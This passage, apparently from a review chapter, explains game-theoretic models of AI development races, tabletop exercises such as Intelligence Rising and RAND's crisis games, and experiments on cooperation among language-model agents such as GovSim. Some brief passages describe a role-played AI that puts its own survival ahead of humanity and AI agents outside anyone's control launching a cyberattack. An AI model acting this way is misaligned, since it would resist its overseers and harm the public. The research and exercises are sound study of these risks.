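Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε*se*/*μ*. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, because it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and winning now carries a higher risk of disaster. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. When *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 1 and there is no risk, but five teams choose *s* = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

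Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

This race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capability. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take, so the winner is reckless only when every team happens to be weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. But whether public knowledge increases the danger depends on the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, two teams face a 67 per cent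 risk if they know everything about each other and a 78 per cent risk if each knows only its own capability.

More rivals usually raise the risk too. The exception is a race in which skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At *μ* = 10 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

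### When luck decides the winner

In this model the best score always wins, however small the margin, but research rarely works like that. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) keeps most of the set-up for a race between two states but adds an element of chance. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time at *m* = 1, 73 per cent at *m* = 10 and 99 per cent at *m* = 50.

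In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners adds so little to the chance of winning that even close rivals cut few, while a state that can see it is far behind has no reason to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and see a case for secrecy near the end.

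The modellers illustrate this with Cold War cases, such as the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which Soviet boasts helped to create. By 1961 the United States had built 40 missiles and the Soviet Union 4. The modellers argue that there might have been less of a race if the Soviet Union had shown its real strength. The satellite Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it set off another race. But the modellers chose the cases themselves, and there is only one for each combination of public or private knowledge and a small or large gap. The cases show that the model can describe history, which is a much weaker test than predicting it.

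The value of *m* for AI is hard to estimate. A company that expects the first superhuman AI researcher to decide the outcome will act as if *m* were high, whether or not it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, hype about rapid, certain progress can increase the risk.

### Two firms that can change speed

So far each side has chosen only once. Real developers watch each other and can respond, and any joint slowdown would depend on that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, with two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. The economists ask when such firms would develop AI no faster than safety improves, as several heads of AI companies urged in September 2026.

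At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety is a threshold that rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk unless the more capable firm is above the threshold. When it is, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms pause then, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with their existing capability.

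The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is about 59 per cent. The hazard can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it.

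A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, two firms that advance together both earn more. The discount rate *r* measures how much less the firms value profit the later it arrives. It must be larger than α − β, or the total value of future profits would be infinite.

In this example, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and the hazard is constant. Each extra unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4, and each unit its rival gains divides that profit by about 2.7. Both firms start at the safety threshold, each earning profit at a rate of 1.

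If they pace, both capabilities grow at speed 0.5 and profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. With profits starting at 1 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If they race, profits grow at rate 1, but the hazard adds to the discount rate because developers earn future profits only if they survive. Racing is therefore worth 1/(3 − 1 + hazard), or 1/(2 + hazard).

### Where pacing and racing are equilibria

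Fudenberg and Koh's theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together, and here it equals 0.5. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms are better off racing, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.

The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 here. It applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival who will race regardless. The rival's progress will hurt the leader's profits whatever the leader does, so β drops out, and the leader weighs the hazard against all of its own extra growth. Above this cutoff, a leader on the threshold would rather slow down even if its rival never does, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

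| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria at *g* = 0.5 | Equilibria at *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.4 | Racing only | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing | Pacing only |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Pacing only | Pacing only |

(The values of pacing are for *g* = 0.5. At *g* = 0.8 pacing is worth 0.455.)

The first row is the most troubling because both firms prefer to race, even though racing forever at any constant hazard eventually ends in disaster. At a hazard of 0.3, this takes 3.3 units of time on average. The firms accept this because, at a discount rate of 3, they value a profit one unit from now at only 5 per cent of its face value. Neither firm has misunderstood the other, so talking wouldn't change their preference.

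At 0.9, both firms prefer pacing to racing, and they can sustain it if each paces until either one breaks away, then races forever. The rival would see the break and respond immediately, so a firm that broke away would get 0.345, the value of a joint race, instead of the 0.4 from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when progress is visible and the hazard is below the upper cutoff, firms that start level on the threshold can sustain pacing if and only if it is worth at least as much to them as racing.

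But racing remains an equilibrium at 0.9, much as both hunters can end up chasing hares in the Stag Hunt. Suppose one firm is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival then paces too, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Racing immediately is worth 0.345, so a leader that is sure its rival will race should race too.

On these numbers, the racing equilibrium also seems fragile when the lead is small. A leader that slows down loses about 0.005 if the rival keeps racing and gains about 0.025 if the rival slows down too, so a 17 per cent chance of the rival joining in is enough to make slowing down worthwhile. This depends on the leader being able to see immediately what the rival does and to resume racing at full speed.

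"Pacing only" also needs a qualification. If two firms are level and one slows down while the other races, the firm that slows gives up profit without reducing the risk, because the more capable firm determines the risk. So even at a hazard of 1.2, a firm that is certain its level rival will race forever should race too. The theorem rules this out because a rival that found itself ahead on the threshold would gain by slowing down, so the certainty would be misplaced. In practice, a company might still believe that a competitor or a foreign government will race forever.

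Faster safety progress reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing, so raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs approach zero as the speed of safety progress approaches the firms' top speed. But if the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm takes longer to get far ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium however fast safety improves. With the same α, β and *r*, and *g* close to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria if the hazard rises by between 2 and 4 for each unit of distance.

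### Starting too late

These comparisons all assume that the firms start on the safety threshold. If capability is already above it, firms that pause still face the hazard while their profits don't grow, so a long enough pause isn't worth it. With the hazard at 0.9, two evenly matched firms will wait for safety only if it can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, both do better by racing forever, even though they would have preferred to pace had they started on the threshold. Two firms that race from the threshold reach the point where waiting is no longer worth it after about 0.12 units of time.

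So the pacing equilibrium doesn't lead to pacing from every starting point, as Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge. For real companies, much depends on whether their best systems are already ahead of what safety researchers can handle. If they are, an agreement would need to compensate the firms for waiting, or someone would have to force them to wait.

Pausing works better in the economists' earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). There, the danger comes from developing a more capable system, which might cross an unknown threshold and trigger disaster. A system that has already proved harmless stays harmless, so a pause removes the risk at once and firms can stop at any level of capability. It is unclear which model describes AI better. An AI system that has run for a year without trouble may be safe, or it may be waiting for an opportunity to cause harm, or somebody may yet find a way to misuse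 it.

### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to bring in profit and create risk, only after a delay *L*. A firm can then race in secret for *L* units of time while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival sees the first evidence and starts racing, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it never loses.

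In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating is the sum of profits before and after detection. Profits before detection grow quickly because the rival is still pacing. Profits after detection are those of a joint race, multiplied by e^(0.5*L*) because the cheater's lead is permanent. The total is 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4*L*), while pacing is worth 0.4 for any *L*.

| Delay *L* | Value of cheating |
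|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

The firms therefore keep pacing only if internal models stay unseen for at most about 0.61 units of time. If models stay unseen for longer, the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both are still better off if both pace (0.4) than if neither does (0.345), but each gains by cheating while the other paces.

The permitted delay is very sensitive to the hazard. It is 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8, but only 0.09 at 0.6. At a hazard of 1 or more, any delay is permitted, because racing in secret is too dangerous to be worth it even if the rival never finds out. Below 0.5, no delay is short enough, because the firms don't want to pace at all. So visibility matters most between 0.5 and 1, where the firms want to pace but the danger alone wouldn't stop them from racing in secret.

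The figure of 0.61 does not give a realistic delay in months. If firms discount profits at 10 per cent a year, *r* = 3 makes one unit of time 30 years and the permitted delay 18 years. But on that scale two racing firms' profits would grow by about 3 per cent a year, and AI companies have been growing many times faster. The example shows how the forces combine, but nobody has yet fitted the model to real companies.

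Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. In their model, faster detection can only help, but this isn't true in general. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible and each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and faster detection can do harm because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation. If both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe enough again only when detection is faster still.

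The two models differ on whether a firm that stops can start again. Pausing a training run is closer to the September model, because the company can resume it next week. A company that lets its researchers leave or gives up its computing contracts may not be able to restart, so it has more reason to wait for proof before stopping.

### More than two firms

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding rivals usually raises the risk, but the teams in their model couldn't react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, the limit on how far firms race holds for any number of firms, provided that they can all see immediately when one stops. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop, and that the last firm still racing will prefer to stop too.

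Fudenberg and Koh prove their September theorem only for two firms, and adding more could make slowing down together easier or harder. Suppose each additional rival reduces every firm's profits by the same amount, with α = 2, β = 0.5 and *g* = 0.5. By the reasoning behind the two cutoffs, moving from two firms to three should lower the first cutoff from 0.75 to 0.5, because each firm gains less from racing together. The second should stay at 1. Firms would then want to pace at lower hazards than before, but they could also get stuck in a race that nobody wants over a wider range of hazards. Each firm would also have to trust two rivals instead of one.

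Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, the leader waits and lets the firm behind catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states that can wait until they understand a technology better. In this model, the danger from a state that is behind depends on how hostile and how capable it is. A moderately hostile state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile state that is only a little behind is willing to cut corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A leader that waits for its rival may therefore make everyone safer in some races and less safe in others.

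### A hazard that nobody knows

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the hazard, but real AI developers disagree about it by enormous factors, which makes racing more likely. Suppose that one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The second values racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.4, so it races, and the first cannot prevent this by slowing down. The firm with the lowest estimate sets the pace for both, and when there are more firms, at least one is more likely to have a low estimate.

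Shared uncertainty about the hazard can also lead firms to race, though less obviously. If both firms know that the hazard is 0.6, racing is worth 0.385 and they prefer to pace. If they instead think it equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, which also averages 0.6, racing is worth the average of 0.5 and 0.313, or 0.406, and they prefer to race. If the technology turns out to be safe, racing firms earn growing profits forever. If it turns out to be dangerous, they lose everything early, but the later profits would have been heavily discounted anyway, so the loss is smaller than the gain.

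This leaves out learning. Firms that pace for a while might find out which hazard they face before exposing themselves to it, which would make pacing more attractive. How much they would learn is unclear, because some dangers may appear only in systems above the threshold. If both effects are present, the direction of their net effect is unknown.

### Safety progress that somebody has to make

Treating *g* as fixed is perhaps the least realistic assumption, because many safety researchers work for the firms in the race. If a slowdown frees staff and computing power for safety work, *g* rises and pacing becomes easier to sustain. But if safety researchers need the newest models to study, slowing down could lower *g*. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing remains the better choice for both firms as long as safety advances at 0.1 or more under pacing, which is a fifth of its assumed speed.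 With a smaller hazard, *g* could not fall as far before pacing stopped being the better choice.

Firms left to choose how much safety research to do would probably do too little, because their rivals also benefit from the results. Pacing would then be slower and harder to sustain than it needs to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect in races where the loser can also cause a disaster. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and no state knows its own capability, each state makes 45 per cent less safety effort than it would if only the winner's effort counted. This assumes that its effort was below the maximum to begin with.

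Better safety doesn't always lower the risk, either. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, making a dangerous version of a technology safer can lead states to choose it over a less dangerous version they would otherwise have used. This can offset part of the safety benefit or even outweigh it. The September model doesn't include this effect because its firms choose only how fast to go.

### Disasters that cost more than lost profit

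Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as a firm's loss from a disaster, but they note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about harm to everyone else. In the example with a hazard of 0.3, each firm would have to lose about 0.38 more in a disaster for pacing to be as attractive as racing. That is nearly the whole value of a firm that paces. A legal penalty could hardly impose this loss, because a firm whose profits have ended forever has nothing left to pay with. The loss would have to matter to the people who run the firm, for example because they expect to be among the victims.

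Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is safer, or at least no less safe, when participants would on average lose more from a disaster. But one careless participant can undo some of this, because a state that fears disaster cuts its own safety efforts when it faces a rival that doesn't.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much darker conclusion: when the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the disaster, players race however large the disaster is. This could happen if a firm is sure that its rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, and the disaster would hurt both firms equally whoever caused it. The disaster is then as likely and as harmful to the firm whether it races or slows down, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. Two level firms in the September model fall into the same trap when each is certain that the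 other will race.

A larger disaster thus gives firms more reason to want a joint slowdown, but no reason to slow down alone if they think their rivals won't follow. States may be better placed than firms to slow down together, since they bear more of the harm to society. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

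Firms that ignore the cost to others may also cooperate in ways that outsiders wouldn't choose. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms more patient than those in the worked example can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Neither firm would want to break this arrangement, but it exposes everyone else to a risk that pacing would have avoided.

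## What do people do when they play the parts of companies and governments?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can choose only how fast to go. Real companies and governments can also hack a rival, blockade a port, or sign a treaty and secretly break it. A tabletop exercise is a structured role-play in which people make the decisions of the actors in a scenario. Players can propose almost anything, including moves like these.

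Each team receives a role and goals, and may know things that the other teams don't. The teams choose their moves before learning what the others chose. A facilitator then decides what the moves lead to and describes the new situation, and the next turn begins. Each actor's responses therefore come from people pursuing that actor's goals rather than from one writer's guesses. The data are the moves, the players' reasons for them, and any notes from the session.

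### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as a free-form role-play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, and gained fixed rules in 2019. An early description, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), recommended role-play partly for its forecasting record in fields such as business and politics. The designers now describe the game as mainly a teaching tool that is also useful for exploring possible futures. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a session takes four to five hours, and attempts to make it much shorter have failed.

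*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies, for instance the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In each turn, a team decides how to spend its research budget and takes two policy actions, which it can invent freely. A government that uses both actions to try to win an election has none left for AI that turn.

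Teams may keep their actions or their research secret. In one turn, the Chinese government might order a break-in at Alphabet's laboratories while Alphabet, unaware, opens research centres in Europe and Africa. The facilitator decides the result with dice and the teams' scores for military, cyber and "soft" power (influence).

Teams do research to move up a chart of technologies with four levels. The top level is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and everyone loses under certain conditions. When a team deploys top-level AI, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

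What players do depends a lot on the moderator. In a Paris session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. A specialist on China might have disagreed, but the players had to continue as if it were true.

### What happened in 43 games

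Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took nearly 200 hours. The three facilitators each listed the lessons they remembered, using any records they had made. A fourth author, who had not run any games, then led a session to group their answers.

Races developed in most games, often with governments backing companies as their champions. Companies tended to leave safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy top-level AI the chance to wait, but no team in any game delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

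This is surprising because many players came from groups that worry about AI risk, and one would expect them to be more willing to wait than real executives. But people who expect companies to be reckless may play them that way. Some teams did agree to stop before anyone reached the top level, which often prevented a catastrophe. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms have less reason to wait once they have gone too far.

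More than one team often reached top-level AI on the final turn. Each team rolled separately for safety, and one failure led to a bad ending. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64 per cent of the time, and three would all be safe 51 per cent of the time.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Armstrong and colleagues' race model doesn't allow such attacks, since a team that falls behind can only cut its own safety precautions. The facilitators think the losing side attacked because it feared having to live under its rival's system indefinitely. They came to see guaranteeing each state's independence as critical when one system is likely to dominate. However, the loser knows that the winner could break this guarantee once it had the technology.

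### How agreements broke

Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the parties had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Deals drafted hurriedly near the end of a game often broke down and led to cyberattacks or fighting.

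This may exaggerate how often real agreements would fail. The facilitator's question prompts everyone to think about cheating, and near the end of a session little time is left for anyone to retaliate. The restaurant assistants had a reason to hold back only because they might meet again, and players on the last turn of a game don't have that reason. Real ministers would have to live with the consequences of breaking a treaty. But a government that expects the first top-level AI to settle the contest for good might also behave as if it were on the last turn.

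Hacking upset the players' plans more than anything else. The theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games, and victims often discovered it only near the end. Surprisingly often, one side led in research and the other in cyber power, so a single theft could change which side was ahead. The facilitators noticed that building up military power caused less instability than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because other teams can see a military buildup, while a team can prepare for hacking in secret.

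### Which results did the designers put there?

Government teams usually reacted late. Some were still working on misinformation while companies were close to top-level AI, and their policies for one problem did little about the next. Passive governments fell behind because the designers built the game so that companies would outrun any government that didn't act early. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, although they now say the pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate. It is more informative that players with some knowledge of AI rarely acted early, even after falling behind several times in one session.

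Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort the recurring storylines into twelve clusters and name the rules connected with most of them. The other main storylines raise the same question of how much came from the players:

| Storyline | What players typically did | What the rules or the facilitator contributed |
|---|---|---|
| National blocs | China's government and its technology company planned together at one table; the US government courted American companies | They were separate teams, and nobody told them to join forces |
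| Nationalisation | China took over its companies; the United States more often settled for partnerships | American attempts had to pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress |
| Taiwan | China blockaded or invaded it, which slowed AI progress without stopping it | The facilitator decided how much research slowed |
| American elections | A change from a Democratic to a Republican president often ended earlier policies and agreements | Dice decided an election every two turns, with allowance for events |
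| Autonomous weapons | The US government offered companies resources to build them; some companies refused | The weapons were on the technology chart |
| Hoarding | Teams competed for researchers, data and chips | More research capacity meant faster progress |
| Falling stability | Global stability dropped from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | New AI products created problems that lowered the score if nobody dealt with them |

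The first row is probably the best evidence here about behaviour, because the players did something the rules didn't ask for. The row on nationalisation reflects the facilitators' view of American politics more than the players' behaviour. That view may well be right, but running the game again can't confirm it.

### Why the games can't give probabilities

The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the results are mostly given as "often" or "in quite a few games" and rest partly on memories up to four years old. Even if the 17 recorded games were independent, the figure for a storyline that appeared in half of them would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way. The games weren't independent, because the facilitators exchanged lessons as they went along.

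More records would not solve the larger problem, which is that the outcomes depend on who judges and who plays. The same three people helped to design the game, judged the moves and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. If 30 of the 43 games had ended in war, we would learn how this game tends to go with these players and judges, but not how likely a war over AI is.

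Teams playing China tended to take AI safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. But most players were American or European, and the facilitators doubt that players portray a country accurately just because they feel confident doing so. So the finding is better evidence of what Western AI specialists think of China than of what China would do.

However, a single game can show that a strategy exists or that the designers have missed something. For example, computing power proved so important in play that the facilitators gave it separate rules at a participant's request. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list as a weakness that the game's technology companies are all giants, whereas start-ups produced much of the most innovative AI of those years. Anyone can check such a gap against the real world without knowing how likely any of the game's stories is.

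### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's games are shorter, and all the players are on the same side. For two hours, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They face a crisis in two stages, and notetakers record the discussion. Rich Girven, who works on the series, describes its aim as preparation rather than prediction. He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so.

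*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second turn, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and the responses suited to an attack by China were incompatible with those suited to a rogue AI. A government that wrongly blames another country could start a conflict with a partner it needs.

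In another scenario, China launches a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) within a year. An American company then claims to have built it already and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players disagreed across six runs of the scenario. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back. Those who worried most about safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Race modellers have to put a number on how bad a rival's victory would be, but players with the same briefing could not agree on how bad it would be.

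### Giving the AI a player

Unlike Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise gives the AI systems a player of their own. Eight to 14 people play for four hours, starting from a point in *AI 2027* at which an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. A later version, which the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, starts in January 2028.

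In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could, so the exercise may understate the danger from a misaligned AI. It may also overstate the danger, because a person assigned to play a rogue AI will probably want to act like one.

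The AI Futures Project had run the exercise more than 30 times when it summarised the results. Most runs ended with superintelligence. Cyberattacks occurred in every run, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a world war in a few. In some runs the governments were too inattentive and lost power to the leading company.

### Where the exercises agree

Hacking is central in all three sets of games, and governments struggle to keep up with companies. Competition with China also makes caution harder. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games up to May 2026. Players in these games feared that rapid adoption of AI would cause unrest at home and that slowing down would let China get ahead, and they found no easy way to avoid both risks.

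Some of this agreement comes from how the games are designed. RAND's researchers start each game with a crisis because they expect crises to drive American policy on AI, so their players have little chance to act before one. The AI Futures Project starts its game after China's theft. Exercises that share these premises will tend to produce similar stories, whoever plays them.

Governments' dependence on AI companies for information has somewhat better support, because it also came up among officials whose job is to handle such crises. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three games, one each with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. The officials had no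 independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on the developer's assessment. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. In the second turn, a rival model with similar abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download, and whatever influence the officials had over the first developer did not help them deal with it.

None of these exercises shows whether a particular change, such as stricter verification, would have made an agreement last. Testing that would take many runs that differ in only one respect, and senior officials rarely have time for them. Language models can play the parts instead, as they did in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), in a game between two nuclear-armed states. Using models makes it easier to repeat a game, but someone would still have to show that they decide as senior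 officials do.

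## How do groups of AI agents behave in experiments and in deployment?

Language models can take the place of busy officials in games. Games between models are also useful for studying how AI agents will treat one another, because the models are themselves early examples of such agents.

### How a simulation works

The experimenter writes each agent a prompt that describes its role, its goal and the rules. In every round, a program shows the agents the state of the game, collects their moves and works out the result. Many simulations also let the agents exchange messages. At the end, the program calculates scores. The experimenter repeats the run because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt.

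*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that later researchers have often reused. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others caught and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out and the run ends. Otherwise it ends after 12 months.

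The five agents can catch half the fish each month without shrinking the stock. A full lake holds 100 tons, so they can take 50 tons, or 10 each. If each agent takes 12 instead, they catch 60 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20, which double to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. They have caught 160 tons in all, when 10 tons each per month would have given them 600 over the year.

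Even a selfish agent loses by overfishing early if the others are careful. An agent that takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10 gains 10 tons, but the lake then refills only to 80. If everyone takes a tenth of the stock from then on, each agent gets 8 tons a month instead of 10 for the remaining 11 months, so the greedy agent loses 22 tons to gain 10. Taking more benefits an agent only in the last few months, or if it expects the others to empty the lake anyway. The second case resembles the Stag Hunt, where a hunter who doubts his partner hunts hares instead of the stag.

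### Two rules of the road

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues tested this with pairs of AI drivers that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One model described the scene in words, and two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, each chose what to do. The experimenters had trained one copy on American examples, in which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian examples, in which they pull over to the left. These pairs failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without the extra training.

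The high failure rate isn't surprising, since the experimenters had taught the drivers to pull over to opposite sides. The low rate for the untrained pairs is more informative, because they had no chance to agree on a side. Two copies of the same model have the same habits, which was usually enough for them to coordinate. Adapting each copy to its home market, as a car maker might well do, removed this advantage without making either driver worse at home.

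One message could have solved the problem, because once one car announces which side it will take, the other does best to follow, and neither gains by lying. The danger is greatest when there is no time to talk or nobody realises that they need to agree. More capable models won't necessarily avoid such failures. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites recent experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

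### Who empties the lake?

In 2024, most models did badly at GovSim. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 of them on the lake and on two other stories with the same arithmetic, about a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. They ran each story five times per model. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, and most models never did. Agents based on Llama 3 8B, a small model, used up the resource in the first month.

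Piatti and colleagues concluded that the agents failed mostly because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their choices. The greedy agent's behavior supports this, since an agent that had worked out those effects would have little reason to strip a full lake in the first month. When the experimenters added a hint to the prompt, the resource lasted significantly longer. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the hint gives a specific amount and states that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than that. The study also found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the hint, while small ones failed without it.

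The hint therefore gives the agents part of the reasoning they would otherwise have to do themselves. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves it out for this reason when it uses GovSim to test a method of coordination. It also leaves out the monthly discussion, which reduced overuse by 21 per cent in the original experiment. About 62 per cent of what the agents said in those discussions was negotiation.

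Poor foresight is not the whole problem, because models that reason better can cooperate worse. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared seven families of models in public goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the total and shares it equally. If four players' contributions are doubled, every pound that a player puts in returns 50p to that player and 50p to each of the others. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping the money. Ordinary models cooperated steadily and used rewards to encourage cooperation. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperation declined or fluctuated.

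These results are consistent once we compare the games' incentives. In the lake game, restraint usually pays even for a selfish agent, so an agent that thinks further ahead takes less. In the public goods game, each contribution costs the contributor money whatever the others do, and an agent that calculates its payoff will notice this. Better reasoning therefore helps agents cooperate when shortsightedness was stopping them, but it can reduce cooperation when they were cooperating out of habit.

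The prompt can change what an agent reasons about. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed a shared resource better than shortsighted ones. Considering the future probably helps most in games like the lake, where those consequences fall on the agent itself.

Published GovSim scores make it hard to tell how much newer models have improved, because papers measure survival differently. Piatti and colleagues report the share of runs that lasted all 12 months, while *Theory of Scene* reports the share of months survived. GPT-4o scored 53 per cent on the first measure, but its runs lasted 9.3 months on average, so the same runs would have scored 78 per cent on the second.

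Cooperation among the 2024 agents was also fragile. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a pattern, then added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit. The share of runs that lasted a full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. The difference was only three runs in 15 and could easily be chance, but the catches also became much less equal. In one successful run, the newcomer began by taking a lot, and the others persuaded it to take less.

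### Reputation over ten generations

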